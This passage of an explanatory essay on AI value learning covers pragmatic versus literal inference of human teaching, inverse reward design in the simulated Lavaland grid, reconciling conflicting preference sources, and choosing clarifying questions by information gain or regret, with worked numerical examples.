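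Part of that gap came from differences between people. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of the people who were just doing the task, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of those asked to teach. Milli and Dragan then simulated a group in which 70 per cent of people taught as the teaching model predicts and the rest acted literally. The pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

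In another model, each person switches between teaching and simply doing the task from one move to the next. The best single estimate for the whole teaching group was that people taught on half their moves. When all the simulated people did this, the pragmatic robot still got 97 per cent right. When the simulation instead gave each person the mixture that fitted them best, the robot's accuracy again fell to 90 per cent.

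Milli and Dragan point out that this explanation is incomplete. Even after losing ten points, the pragmatic robot should have beaten the literal one, so real teachers must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified. They consider these unknown departures the stronger reason to prefer the literal robot.

The evidence is still thin, since it comes from one small grid and fewer than 60 people. Ho and colleagues had also chosen the teaching model's settings to make simulated routes look like human ones, not to make inference accurate, so another pragmatic robot might have done better. But the test does show that a robot using a respectable model of teaching, adjusted to these same people, made no better inferences than one that took their behaviour at face value.

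Human observers did slightly better than the pragmatic robot. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, showed the same routes to new participants, who judged which colours were safe. For both kinds of route, some participants were told that the person on screen was trying to show them the answer. This instruction raised the odds of a correct judgement by a factor of 1.14. Watching a route from the teaching group raised the odds by a factor of 1.5, whatever the observer expected. The benefit of expecting a teacher did not differ detectably between the two kinds of route, so mistakenly expecting a lesson did no measurable harm.

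This is evidence against the idea that pragmatic reading necessarily backfires, though the observers may have applied it less strictly than a program would. Their confidence gives more reason for caution. Expecting a teacher raised it about as much as actually watching one did (3.6 and 3.3 points on a 100-point scale), but improved accuracy much less.

An assistant could also remain unsure whether a person is teaching it and try to infer this from their behaviour. Ho and colleagues built a simulated observer that did this, and it judged teaching more likely when it watched the teaching group. But Milli and Dragan found that their pragmatic robot did no better when they replaced its model of a pure teacher with the mixture of teaching and doing, even though the mixture predicted people's routes far better.

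### Why a better prediction can give a worse inference

Milli and Dragan explain that a more accurate human model might not help, because a model can predict people's behaviour well without being good for inferring what they want. They prove this with a small abstract example, which is easy to restate as a situation in a kitchen.

An assistant sees a person's first move each morning and tries to infer whether she wants coffee or tea. Over nine mornings, she does the following:

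| Her first move | When she wants coffee | When she wants tea |
|---|---|---|
| Grinds beans | 2 | 0 |
| Fills the kettle | 1 | 2 |
| Fetches the teapot | 0 | 4 |

Two models of a woman's behaviour both predict that on coffee mornings she grinds beans with probability 2/3 and fills the kettle with probability 1/3. For tea mornings, Model A predicts that she fills the kettle with probability 1/3 and fetches the teapot with probability 2/3, which matches the record exactly. Model B reverses these two probabilities.

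The predictive likelihood is the probability a model assigns to her moves, given what she wanted. It is (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³ for model A and (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵ for model B, so her moves are four times as likely under A as under B.

The inferential likelihood is the probability that an assistant using the model would give to what she wanted, after seeing her moves. Suppose the assistant begins each morning thinking coffee and tea equally likely. Under both models, beans always mean coffee and the teapot always means tea, so only the three kettle mornings matter. Under Model A, the kettle is uninformative, so the assistant gives the right drink a probability of 1/2 each time, or (1/2)³ = 1/8 over the three mornings. Under Model B, the kettle means tea with probability 2/3, so the assistant gives the right drink 1/3 on the coffee morning and 2/3 on each of the two tea mornings, which comes to 1/3 ×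 (2/3)² = 4/27. Model B therefore has the higher inferential likelihood (about 0.148, compared with 0.125), even though it predicts her behaviour less well.

The paper prints the last exponent as 3, but it should be 2 because there are only two tea mornings. The conclusion therefore holds, though an exponent of 3 would give 8/81, about 0.099, and reverse it.

In this example, model B wins by luck. She wanted tea on six of the nine mornings, but the assistant started by assuming that tea and coffee were equally likely, and model B's error happens to cancel out that wrong assumption. If the assistant had started with the correct odds of two to one for tea, model A would have scored 4/27 (about 0.148) and model B only 16/125 (0.128).

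Even without such luck, a model that predicts people's behaviour better can be a worse guide to their preferences, because much of what it predicts has no bearing on their goals. For example, a model might predict her movements better by learning which hand she uses to open the cupboard, but this doesn't help infer which drink she wants. If it also became slightly worse at predicting whether she wants coffee or tea, its predictions would be better overall but less useful for learning her preferences.

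This matters for anyone who chooses a human model by how well it fits recorded behaviour, which is the obvious method. Milli and Dragan suggest choosing by inferential likelihood instead. They warn that this is harder to calculate because it involves every possible goal at once. It also requires records in which the person's true goal is known. Those are easy to get in an experiment that assigns the goals, but much harder to get in ordinary life.

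### Whether control outweighs the risk

Lazarski and Fisac wrote their 2026 paper partly in reply to this worry that models of humans are fragile. They think a pragmatic robot gives people more control than a literal one and avoids the literal robot's overconfidence.

In their block-building game, when one person in five wanted shape A, the pragmatic robot did better on average only if more than half of people taught. Suppose instead that only one person in ten wants A and that the robot knows this. With the game's scoring, where a perfect result earns 2 points, the average scores are:

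| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| She teaches | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| She ignores the robot | 1.8 | 1.1 |

Milli and Dragan's ranking necessarily holds. The pragmatic robot gains 0.2 with teachers and loses 0.7 with everyone else, so it does better on average only if more than 78 per cent of people teach. More generally, if a share b of people want A, with b below 1/3, the pragmatic robot does better only if the share who teach is above (1 − 3b)/(1 − b). When few people want the shape that the literal robot never builds, the pragmatic robot misinterprets many people to help a few.

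Lazarski and Fisac's reply is right about what a person could achieve in this game once she knew how the robot would respond. She could always get the full 2 points with the pragmatic robot, while no amount of practice would get her shape A with the literal one. But Milli and Dragan ask how well a robot serves people who behave as they already do.

Which question matters more depends on whether people get a chance to learn. Someone who works with the same robot every day will notice that a block at the side produces shape A, and will stop placing one there when she wants B. But if she uses the robot only once, for a task with serious consequences, she can't learn this, and greater responsiveness can work against her because the robot also responds to choices she made for no particular reason. Lazarski and Fisac have no evidence on how quickly people would learn.

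Milli and Dragan suggest that it might be better to work on robots that people find easy to teach, and that simpler robots may be easier to teach. The tile data fit this idea, as does the kitchen experiment by Malik and colleagues, where most of the benefit came from the person's teaching. The block-building game is an exception, because a literal robot there can be impossible to teach.

### Short messages between people with different expectations

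Pragmatic reading is fragile because each side relies on a guess about what the other expects. The same problem arises in the theory of data compression, in a form that lets us calculate how much efficiency we lose by making a code robust.

An efficient code gives short messages to likely meanings. In an extreme version, the sender says "1" for whatever both sides think most likely, "2" for the next most likely, and so on. Suppose a person ranks her possible orders as tea, coffee, soup and toast, while her assistant puts toast first and leaves the others in the same order. The assistant will then misread every number. This can happen even if the probabilities they assign differ only slightly. Juba, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *Compression without a common prior*, point out that Huffman codes, a standard method of compression, are fragile in the same way.

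They asked how much longer messages must be for the receiver to understand them despite such disagreement. Let p(m) be the probability that the sender gives to a meaning m before any message is sent, and q(m) the probability that the receiver gives to it. Then p and q are α-close if, for every meaning, neither probability is more than α times the other. If α = 1, the sender and receiver agree completely, and if α = 2, their probabilities for any meaning may differ by up to a factor of two.

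In their scheme, both sides share a dictionary in which a short message can have many meanings. The receiver picks whichever listed meaning it considers most likely. The sender uses the shortest message for which her intended meaning is, by her own estimate, more than α² times as likely as any other meaning listed for it. This guarantees that the receiver understands her. If p(m) > α² × p(m′) for every rival meaning m′, then

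q(m) ≥ p(m)/α > α × p(m′) ≥ q(m′)

so the receiver must also consider m more likely than m′.

For example, suppose "coffee" can mean black coffee or coffee with milk, and α is 2. If a person thinks the assistant has good reason to expect black coffee, and considers it ten times as likely as coffee with milk, she can just say "coffee", since 10 is more than 4. If she considers it only three times as likely, the assistant's own estimate might favour milk, so she should say "black coffee".

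The average length of a message in this scheme is at most

H(p) + 2 log₂ α + 2 bits

where H(p), the entropy of p, is roughly the shortest average length possible when both sides have the same expectations. Juba and colleagues also state that no scheme with the same guarantee can always do better than H(p) + log₂ α. Some extra length is therefore unavoidable, but it grows slowly. Tolerating a twofold disagreement adds at most 4 bits, and tolerating a 1,024-fold disagreement adds at most 22.

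A sender who allows for disagreement can still be brief, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a channel to be both efficient and robust. Removing all ambiguity would require much longer messages. Juba and colleagues show that if every message had only one possible meaning whatever the context, some meanings would need nearly log₂ M bits, where M is the number of meanings, even when both sides already knew what was coming. With 1,024 meanings, that is at least 9 bits.

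The scheme also allows a safe kind of pragmatic reasoning. If a short message has only one meaning, the receiver can assume that the sender would have used it to convey that meaning, and can rule that meaning out whenever she sends something longer. This shortens some messages and never lengthens any. It is safe because it depends only on the dictionary, which both sides can check, whereas the inferences that went wrong in the tile experiment depended on the robot's guess about how the person was likely to behave.

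The guarantee does have limits when the message is about preferences:

- Both sides need the same dictionary, so the scheme offers no protection against the inverted codes that worried Hadfield-Menell. The original version builds the dictionary from random strings that both sides hold. Haramaty and Sudan (2012), in *Deterministic Compression with Uncertain Priors*, studied how far a scheme can do without that shared randomness.
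- The sender has to know α in advance. If the receiver gives no probability at all to what she wants, no value of α is large enough.
- All misunderstandings count equally. Juba and colleagues note that some are far more costly than others, and that a sender may want to take more care to avoid those.

### Training without private conventions

Programs that learn to cooperate by practising together often develop conventions that nobody else could guess, so they score well with each other but badly with unfamiliar partners. Two training methods aim to prevent this, and both suit an assistant that has to work with people it has never met.

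*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull a lever without communicating, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A pair that trains together will settle on one of the nine, but nothing distinguishes it from the other eight. When players from different pairs are then put together, they match one time in nine and score about 0.11 on average.

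In other-play, each program trains with a partner whose choices have been randomly relabelled in ways that leave the rules of the game unchanged. Relabelling can swap the nine equal levers, so agreeing on one of them no longer helps. The tenth lever stays the same, and both players learn to pull it for a reliable 0.9. Hu and colleagues also tried the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Programs trained with other-play did better with unfamiliar partners than programs trained only with copies of themselves, and in a preliminary test they also did better with people.

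The same idea would protect an assistant from some mismatched codes. In the earlier example, the assistant must go to one of four destinations in a row. Suppose it can receive any of four messages with no built-in meaning. If training shuffles the messages, they carry no information, so the assistant learns to ignore them and go to one of the middle destinations, which is safer than reading them backwards. A person can still inform the assistant by walking to her destination, because shuffling the messages doesn't change where she ends up. Other-play therefore gives up arbitrary codes, including useful ones, and keeps signals whose meaning comes from the task.

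It also needs a designer to list the relabellings that leave the game unchanged, and it may leave several equally good conventions to choose from. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) avoids both problems by controlling what a program may conclude from its partner's behaviour. The program learns to play well from now on while assuming that all past moves came from some fixed, simple strategy. If that strategy is to move at random, a partner's choice of move reveals nothing about what the partner knows, so the program can use only the information the move gives under the rules, such as the content of a hint in Hanabi. Hu and colleagues show that the method leads to a single strategy for any given assumption about past moves, so programs trained separately should end up compatible.

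An assistant would need a different starting point, because a person's preferences exist only in her head and no rule of the game reveals them when she acts. If the assistant assumed that she moved at random, it would learn nothing about what she wants. The natural replacement is to assume that she is Milli and Dragan's H0, the person who simply does the task. An assistant that interprets her past moves this way is reading them literally. Off-belief learning can then repeat the process, using the behaviour learned in one round as the assumption for the next. This lets a designer add pragmatic reasoning one step at a time and test each step with real people before adding another.

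## The case for treating a stated goal as evidence

A person can also write her goal down, and an assistant then has to decide how literally to take it. A written goal taken literally is a very efficient way to communicate, because a few numbers determine what a machine should do in every situation it could meet. But she had only some of those situations in mind when she wrote it, and the numbers may be meaningless in the rest. Some researchers therefore want assistants to treat a written goal as evidence about what the person wants, and to interpret it in light of the situations she was thinking about.

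On the AXRP podcast, Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a company that makes robots to tidy living rooms. The company fills a warehouse with mock homes, and its engineers adjust the robot's reward function until the robot behaves well in all of them. The final reward function is good evidence of how the engineers want the robot to behave in similar homes, but poor evidence of how they want it to handle anything the mock homes didn't include.

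Hadfield-Menell argues in his thesis that goals are often the only practical way to describe complicated behaviour, so writing one is useful even if the assistant won't simply pursue it. A goal lets someone ask for behaviour that she could never demonstrate herself. For example, nobody can steer a robot arm with seven joints by setting its motors directly, so engineers specify points for the arm to pass through and let software work out the movements.

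### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a calculation. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly, preferably on dirt rather than grass. She writes a reward function that works well in a development setting containing only dirt, grass and targets. The robot later encounters lava, which she never considered.

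They assume that a designer is more likely to write a goal if it produces behaviour that she truly wants in the development setting:

probability of writing goal g, if the true reward function is r ∝ exp(β × V(g, r))

To find V(g, r), the assistant works out how a robot pursuing g would behave in the development setting, then scores that behaviour by r. The number β measures how good the designer is at choosing goals. Bayes' rule then gives

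probability of r, given g ∝ prior probability of r × exp(β × V(g, r)) / Z(r)

where Z(r) is the sum of exp(β × V(g′, r)) over every goal g′ she could have written.

Suppose β is 1 and, in the development setting, the dirt path takes four steps, a shortcut across grass takes two, and each step lowers Alice's reward by 1. The robot assigns equal probability to crossing the grass lowering her reward by an extra 4 and to it having no extra effect. Alice can write "avoid grass", which leads to the dirt path, or "ignore grass", which leads to the shortcut. She writes "avoid grass".

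If grass is worth −4 to her, the path is worth −4 and the shortcut −6, so she would write "avoid grass" with probability e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or about 0.88. If grass is worth 0, the shortcut is worth −2 and the probability is 0.12. The robot therefore becomes 88 per cent sure that she dislikes grass. Its beliefs about lava don't change, because neither route crosses any, so the value of lava could not have affected her choice.

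Alice's goal leads to the dirt path, which is worth −4 whether or not she minds the grass. Without the division by Z(r), both possibilities would fit her goal equally well and the robot would learn nothing. Z(r) accounts for what she could have achieved by writing something else.

It is also the hardest part to compute. In this example it has two terms, but a real reward function has many adjustable weights, so the sum covers a huge or infinite set of goals. For each one, the robot has to solve a planning problem to find out what behaviour it would produce. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose two approximations:

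- The robot can add up the terms for a random sample of goals, and include the goal that matches r itself. It needs to plan only once for each sampled goal. (The 2017 paper leaves the exponential off the extra term, and Hadfield-Menell restores it in his thesis.)
- The robot can work out how the written goal would make it behave in the development setting, pretend that Alice demonstrated this behaviour β times, and apply ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

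Under the second approximation, the method considers only the behaviour that the written goal produces in the development setting. Suppose Alice had thought of lava and scored it at −100, but never tested the robot on a map with lava. The robot would ignore that number, because it did not affect the behaviour she was judging. This makes the method more robust to carelessly chosen numbers, but it also discards information when the numbers were chosen with care.

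On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell suggested that a designer who realises that something is missing add it to the development setting. He also pointed out that people don't choose these settings at random, and tend to pick ones that bring out what they care about. Anyone who writes a goal for such a system therefore communicates through their choice of setting as well as through the goal.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare treating a stated goal as evidence to pragmatic interpretation in language. Alice writes her goal for a robot that she expects to take it literally, and the actual robot infers what she must have wanted from the fact that she wrote it. Like other pragmatic readers, the robot can misjudge the person. If Alice wrote the goal in a hurry and never checked what it led to, the robot will interpret it as though she had.

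### Acting on an uncertain goal

Once the robot knows that it is unsure about lava, it still has to decide whether to cross it. Suppose that the route through the lava costs 5 and the route round it costs 9, and that the lava itself may be worth +10, 0 or −10 to Alice with equal probability. The totals are:

| | Lava is worth +10 | Lava is worth 0 | Lava is worth −10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
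| Through the lava | 5 | −5 | −15 | −5 | −15 |
| Round it | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 |

A robot that maximises the average goes through the lava despite its uncertainty, just as it would if it had taken Alice's goal literally. A robot that plans for the worst case goes round the lava.

Filan objected on AXRP that maximising expected value is supposed to be the right way to decide. Hadfield-Menell agreed that averaging is reasonable given what the robot knows, since the unfamiliar terrain could equally be a magic carpet that carries it straight to the target. He defended caution as a way to account for the possibility of catastrophic failure, which the robot's beliefs leave out. With the numbers above, averaging would also send the robot around the terrain if the probability of −10 exceeded the probability of +10 by more than 0.4. Making both extremes more likely by the same amount wouldn't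 help, because they would cancel out. Someone would have to specify how much more likely bad surprises are than good ones, which worst-case planning doesn't require.

Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would steer clear of an unfamiliar pot of gold. If it planned strictly for the worst case, it would ignore how likely that case was, and would go round lava if there were even a tiny chance that lava was worth −10. In practice, their robot considers only a random sample of reward functions, drawn according to its beliefs, so the sample size partly determines how cautious it is. A reward function with a probability of 1 per cent turns up in a sample of 50 about 40 per cent of the time, and in a sample of 500 almost always.

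### Why caution needs a reference point

Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that his first attempt at cautious planning failed completely, and that it took him a long time to find out why. It failed because Alice's goal, like any choice, gives no information about how good an option is in absolute terms, so each of the robot's candidates has an arbitrary constant added to all its scores.

Suppose that the robot's calculation happens to subtract 20 from every score in the lava-is-good column and add 20 to every score in the lava-is-bad column:

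| | Lava is worth +10 | Lava is worth 0 | Lava is worth −10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −15 | −5 | 5 | −5 | −15 |
| Round it | −29 | −9 | 11 | −9 | −29 |

The gap between the routes is unchanged in every column, and so are the averages. But the worst case is now −15 for the lava and −29 for the detour, so the cautious robot drives into the lava.

The remedy is to choose one outcome as a reference point, which every candidate must score equally, and to measure everything else against it. If the detour is the reference point, with a score of 0, the lava route scores 14, 4 or −6. Its worst case is below 0, so the robot takes the detour. If the lava route is the reference point instead, the detour scores −14, −4 or 6, and the robot takes the lava route. With two options, the robot picks the reference point unless every candidate scores the other option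 higher.

The reference point therefore determines what the robot does when it is unsure. The robot can't work this out from Alice's goal, since her goal is what it is unsure about. Someone has to decide it in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three possibilities:

- If the reference point is the starting position, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure.
- If it is the average mix of features that Alice's goal produced in the development setting, the robot tries to reproduce that mix.
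- If it is a measure of the total reward available across all possible routes, the robot looks for a route that compares well with the alternatives under every candidate.

The second worked best in their preliminary comparison. They suspect this was because the new maps resembled the old ones, so the robot could usually find a route with familiar features. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation. They also found it safer to take the worst case separately at each step than once for the whole route. With the stepwise approach, a single sampled reward function that scores lava badly is enough to keep the robot off the lava, even if that function scores some other terrain too highly.

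### Tests in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid. The development map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the new maps were 5 per cent lava. The researchers compared how often a robot using the method drove onto lava with how often a robot that pursued the written goal literally did.

In the two simpler tests, the robot could identify the terrain directly. One test repeated Alice's story, where her goal gave lava an arbitrary value because she had never considered it. The other used two sensors that always agreed on the development map. On the new maps, one sensor registered lava as grass and the other registered it as a target. A literal robot may head for the lava if its written goal relies on the second sensor. The cautious robot takes into account that Alice's goal would have worked equally well with either sensor, so it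 heads for a target that both detect. It reliably avoided the lava in both tests.

In the two harder tests, the robot had no label for lava. Each square produced 50 numbers, in a pattern typical of its terrain. Alice wanted to give targets +1, dirt +0.1 and grass −0.2. In the first test, she fitted a formula to examples of those three terrains to predict the score from the 50 numbers. The robot still avoided lava, because formulas that gave the same scores for the familiar patterns gave different scores for lava. In the second test, a program first classified each square as dirt, grass or target, and Alice's goal used the classification. Both robots did worse in this test, partly because the program sometimes classified lava as a target.

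These results show that a robot can recognize where a stated goal is unreliable without explicitly representing what the goal omits. They don't show how well the method would work with people's real goals. The researchers generated the goals themselves, every reward function was a weighted sum, and the maps were small enough for the robot to solve a full planning problem at each stage of its inference. The method also assumes that designers' mistakes are random, although real designers may tend to make the same ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to handling faulty goals, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops the method in that direction.

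### When the evidence conflicts

An assistant that treats a written goal as evidence can combine it with other evidence. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) presents a method in which a designer writes a separate goal for each development setting, instead of one that works in all of them. The robot treats each goal as independent evidence about the same true reward function.

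Bayes' rule combines independent clues by multiplying their probabilities, which can give a badly wrong answer if one of the clues is misleading. Suppose Alice says she wants avocado toast but usually eats cake. Based on what she says, an assistant gives toast a probability of 0.949, cake 0.001 and pasta 0.05. Based on what she eats, it gives cake 0.949, toast 0.001 and pasta 0.05. Multiplying these probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives pasta a probability of 0.57, even though each clue alone made it unlikely.

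*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) argues that an assistant should become less certain about a person's preferences when its sources conflict. In the paper's example, Alice mentions toast but chooses cake. She may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to cake. Even without knowing which explanation is right, the assistant can tell that at least one of its methods for inferring her preferences gave a confident wrong answer.

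They then argue that a wider belief should include compromises between what a person asks for and what their past choices suggest. In one example, Alice asks for the shortest flight but has usually bought cheap ones. The choices are nine hours for $1, five hours for $2, two hours for $6 and one hour for $9. If she values an hour at $1, the five-hour flight is best. If she values it at $1.50, the two-hour flight is best. The assistant should therefore consider all four flights, not just the cheapest and the shortest, and check with her.

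But an assistant can't do anything useful if it treats every question about what the user wants as unsettled. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore want it to act where the sources agree. If both sources lead a robot to wash dishes with soap, it shouldn't have to ask whether to use soap.

Their main method simulates two robots, each pursuing one source's goal, mixes their behaviour in random proportions, and finds reward functions that would explain the mixtures. A robot pursuing any of these reward functions does at least as well, by Alice's true preferences, as the worse of the two original robots. A broader variant also includes goals that take each feature's weight from either source. This covers cases where each source is right about some features and wrong about others, but the number of combinations doubles with every feature on which the sources differ.

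A simulated kitchen shows the tradeoff between the two methods. A robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough for either cake or toast. One source scores cake at 3 and toast at 0, the other does the reverse, and both score pasta at 1. Under the main method, the robot expects Alice to want cake or toast, so it makes dough and can no longer make pasta. Under the broader variant, the robot allows that both scores of 3 could be mistakes, which would make pasta the best choice, so it leaves the flour alone.

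Which robot is right depends on how the sources can be wrong. Making dough is useful progress if one of the sources is correct as a whole, and keeping the flour then wastes time. But if the sources can be wrong about each food separately, making dough may destroy what Alice most wants. Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that the more an assistant relies on its sources, the less protection it has when they are wrong. They tested this only in the toy kitchen.

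### When the author misunderstands the machine

The methods so far assume that the designer knows what her goal will make the machine do in the development setting. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) examines what happens when she is mistaken. In its example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the robot's supervisor has confused the two. Any goal that she considers correct will therefore make the robot press the switch that leads to the unsafe state.

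Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no single "true" reward function that works both in the world as a person imagines it and in the world as it is. They argue that this rules out inverse reward design as a general solution, because that method is meant to find such a function. Their example works only if the person's goal has to reward pressing a particular switch. If the goal could instead reward reaching the safe state, it would work whichever switch led there. The example therefore also supports stating goals as outcomes where possible.

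They propose that the robot instead infer what she expected to happen. They assume that the robot knows how she pictures it and its surroundings, and that she wants it to reach some states and avoid others. The robot works out which plans would be best for her written goal in the world as she imagines it. She can't have meant to forbid any state that one of these plans passes through, or to require any state that one of them misses. The robot then looks for a plan in the real world that avoids everything she might have forbidden and reaches everything she might have required. If it can't find one, it asks her about the states causing the difficulty.

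In five kinds of simulated grid, the robot needed between 1.4 and about 14 questions on average, with the highest average in a grid of 121 squares. No test took more than five minutes on average, while an earlier questioning method failed to finish any within half an hour. A method based on inverse reward design violated between about one and six of the person's expectations on average, but this was a weak version that skipped the inference about reward functions and couldn't ask questions. Mechergui and Sreedharan guarantee that their own robot violates none, provided that the person answers correctly and the robot knows how the person pictures it. The researchers gave the robot that knowledge.

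### Principles for language models

People often give language models goals in ordinary sentences, and the same problem arises. *RewardAnything* (2025) introduces a reward model (a program that scores a language model's answers) that follows principles written in natural language. The paper leaves several questions to later work, including how much small changes in a principle's wording matter and how hard it is to predict all of a principle's consequences.

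Treating a principle as evidence would be one way to approach the second question. Suppose someone writes "prefer short answers" and checks it on trivia questions. She may have meant that answers should be short, or that they shouldn't contain padding. Both meanings rank trivia answers the same way, but they differ on a question about medicines where the shortest answer omits a warning. An assistant told that she had tested the principle only on trivia would have a reason to distrust it on the medicine question.

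Doing this in practice would be much harder than in Lavaland. The set of principles she could have written has no clear limits, and for each one the assistant would have to predict how a model trained on it would behave. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian framework for verifying and refining the objectives of language models, cites inverse reward design. But Hadfield-Menell told AXRP in 2021 that the Bayesian methods of the time couldn't track the kinds of uncertainty he would want in a truly advanced system.

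### Whether such systems are less predictable

Filan raised a different objection on AXRP. His text editor, Emacs, displays whatever he types, while Google tries to guess what he means. He finds Emacs much easier to predict, and he thinks that predictability is especially desirable in AI systems with a large effect on the world.

Hadfield-Menell replied that Emacs does far fewer things, and that for complicated tasks "predictable means predictably bad". A system that can do many things will behave predictably only if people give it enough information to pick out the right behaviour in every case, which they can't do. Alice can predict that a literal robot will maximise the score she wrote, but this doesn't help her foresee that it will drive into lava, because she never thought about lava.

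The reply is strongest for situations that nobody foresaw. In familiar situations, a robot that treats Alice's goal as evidence should behave much like one that takes it literally, because she has already seen what the goal leads to there. Problems can arise when a situation seems ordinary to Alice but is unfamiliar to the robot. For instance, a wet path might produce sensor readings that never occurred in testing, and the robot might then take a long detour for no reason that Alice can see.

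The reference point removes some of this uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that it is where a designer puts in the predictable part of the system's behaviour. For example, if Alice has chosen the starting position as the reference point, she knows that the robot will tend to stay put when it is very unsure. To know which situations will make it unsure, she still needs a record of what the development setting contained.

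## The case for letting the machine ask

A robot that treats a stated goal as evidence can often tell from its own beliefs which parts of the goal it is unsure about. Alice's robot, for example, was uncertain how she felt about lava, and a single question would have settled it. A person may not realise which of her preferences are unclear to an assistant, so some researchers want the assistant to choose the questions.

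*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) also argues that answering questions can take a person less effort than giving more demonstrations. Someone teaching a robot to carry a knife across a cluttered kitchen may steer well clear of the stove but pay less attention to the people, because nobody can attend to everything at once. Asking her to demonstrate again makes her repeat a task she has already struggled with. If the robot shows her two ways of carrying the knife, she only has to pick one. Such questions are meant to teach the robot what she wants, unlike a request for permission before a risky act.

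### What a question is worth

The usual measure of a question's value is information gain, which is how much the assistant expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the person's reward function. Suppose an assistant makes someone's morning drink, and doesn't know whether she wants tea or coffee, with or without milk, in a cup or a flask. If the eight possible reward functions are equally likely, the assistant's uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. "Do you take milk?" splits them into four and four, so a reliable answer supplies 1 bit, and three such questions are enough. "Do you want black tea in a flask?" supplies only 0.54 bits on average, because the answer will usually be no.

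People also make mistakes. The uncertainty in an answer that comes out one way with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If her answers are right 90 per cent of the time, each one contains H(0.9) = 0.47 bits of noise, so a yes/no question yields at most 0.53 bits. Removing all 3 bits of uncertainty takes at least 3/0.53, or about six, questions on average. If the assistant asks about the drink, the milk and the container once each, it gets all three right 73 per cent of the time. If it repeats each question until one answer has come up two more times than the other, it needs 7.3 questions on average and gets all three right 96 per cent of the time.

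None of this helps if she wants cocoa, because the assistant knows what it doesn't know only within its own list of candidates.

When some questions are harder to answer than others, the general formula is

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given r)

where r is a candidate reward function and the average runs over the assistant's beliefs. As *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) explains, the gain is greatest when the assistant can't predict the answer but each candidate on its own predicts it confidently. Suppose the assistant only has to find out whether she prefers coffee or tea, and that her favourite is worth 1 more to her per cup. With β = 1, offering her one cup of either yields 0.16 bits, because she often picks the wrong one. Offering her three cups of either makes the choice matter more, so she chooses more reliably and the question yields 0.72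 bits. Offering her two identical cups of coffee yields nothing. The assistant has no idea which one she will take, but neither choice would tell it anything.

This last case caused trouble for an early method by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues (2017). Their robot chose the question whose answer would remove the most probability from the candidates before rescaling. If the two options are identical, either answer halves every candidate's probability, so the question gets a high score. But rescaling then restores the original probabilities, so the robot learns nothing. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) instead used information gain, which scores that question at zero. *Active Inverse Reward Design* had already applied active questioning to written goals by asking the designer to choose between candidate reward functions.

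Later work has mostly made the calculation more practical. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), the robot starts from demonstrations and then asks questions to refine what it has learned. It picks the best next question rather than the best sequence of questions, because finding the best sequence quickly becomes too hard to compute. Each question also depends on all the earlier answers, so the robot can't prepare several in advance. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) deals with this by choosing questions in batches. The calculation also needs a sample of reward functions drawn from the assistant's beliefs, which is easy to get when the reward function is a weighted sum of a few features but hard when it is a neural network. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) presents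 a way to draw such samples for neural networks.

### Questions that matter and questions that don't

Information gain is measured in bits and doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be. Suppose an assistant is tidying a woman's desk, and her answers to its questions are reliable. It assigns equal probability to her pens belonging in either of two drawers, and a 95 per cent probability to a pile of papers being rubbish. Putting the pens in the wrong drawer would be a loss of 1 to her, throwing away papers she needs would be a loss of 100, and leaving rubbish on the desk would be a loss of 10.

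The assistant can instead choose questions by worst-case regret. An action's regret is how much worse it is than the best available action. The assistant finds the action whose largest possible regret is smallest, then asks the question that would lower that worst-case regret most.

| | Information gain | Worst-case regret afterwards | Average loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 bits | 11 | 5.5 |
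| Ask about the pens | 1 bit | 10 | 5 |
| Ask about the papers | 0.29 bits | 1 | 0.5 |

An assistant guided by information gain asks about the pens, because it already has a good idea about the papers. One that tries to minimise either her worst-case regret or her average loss asks about the papers.

Worst-case regret has the opposite fault, since it doesn't account for how likely a mistake is. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that she needed the papers, the assistant would still ask about them first, though the expected loss from throwing them away would be only 0.0001.

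Regret avoids the need for a reference point, because adding a constant to all of one candidate's scores doesn't change the gaps between actions. But minimising it is less cautious than the worst-case planning that kept Alice's robot off the lava. In that example, driving through the lava can turn out at most 6 worse than going round, while going round can turn out 14 worse than driving through. So a robot that minimised worst-case regret would drive through the lava unless it could ask first. The candidates' scores also have to be on comparable scales, and a person's choices alone can't establish that.

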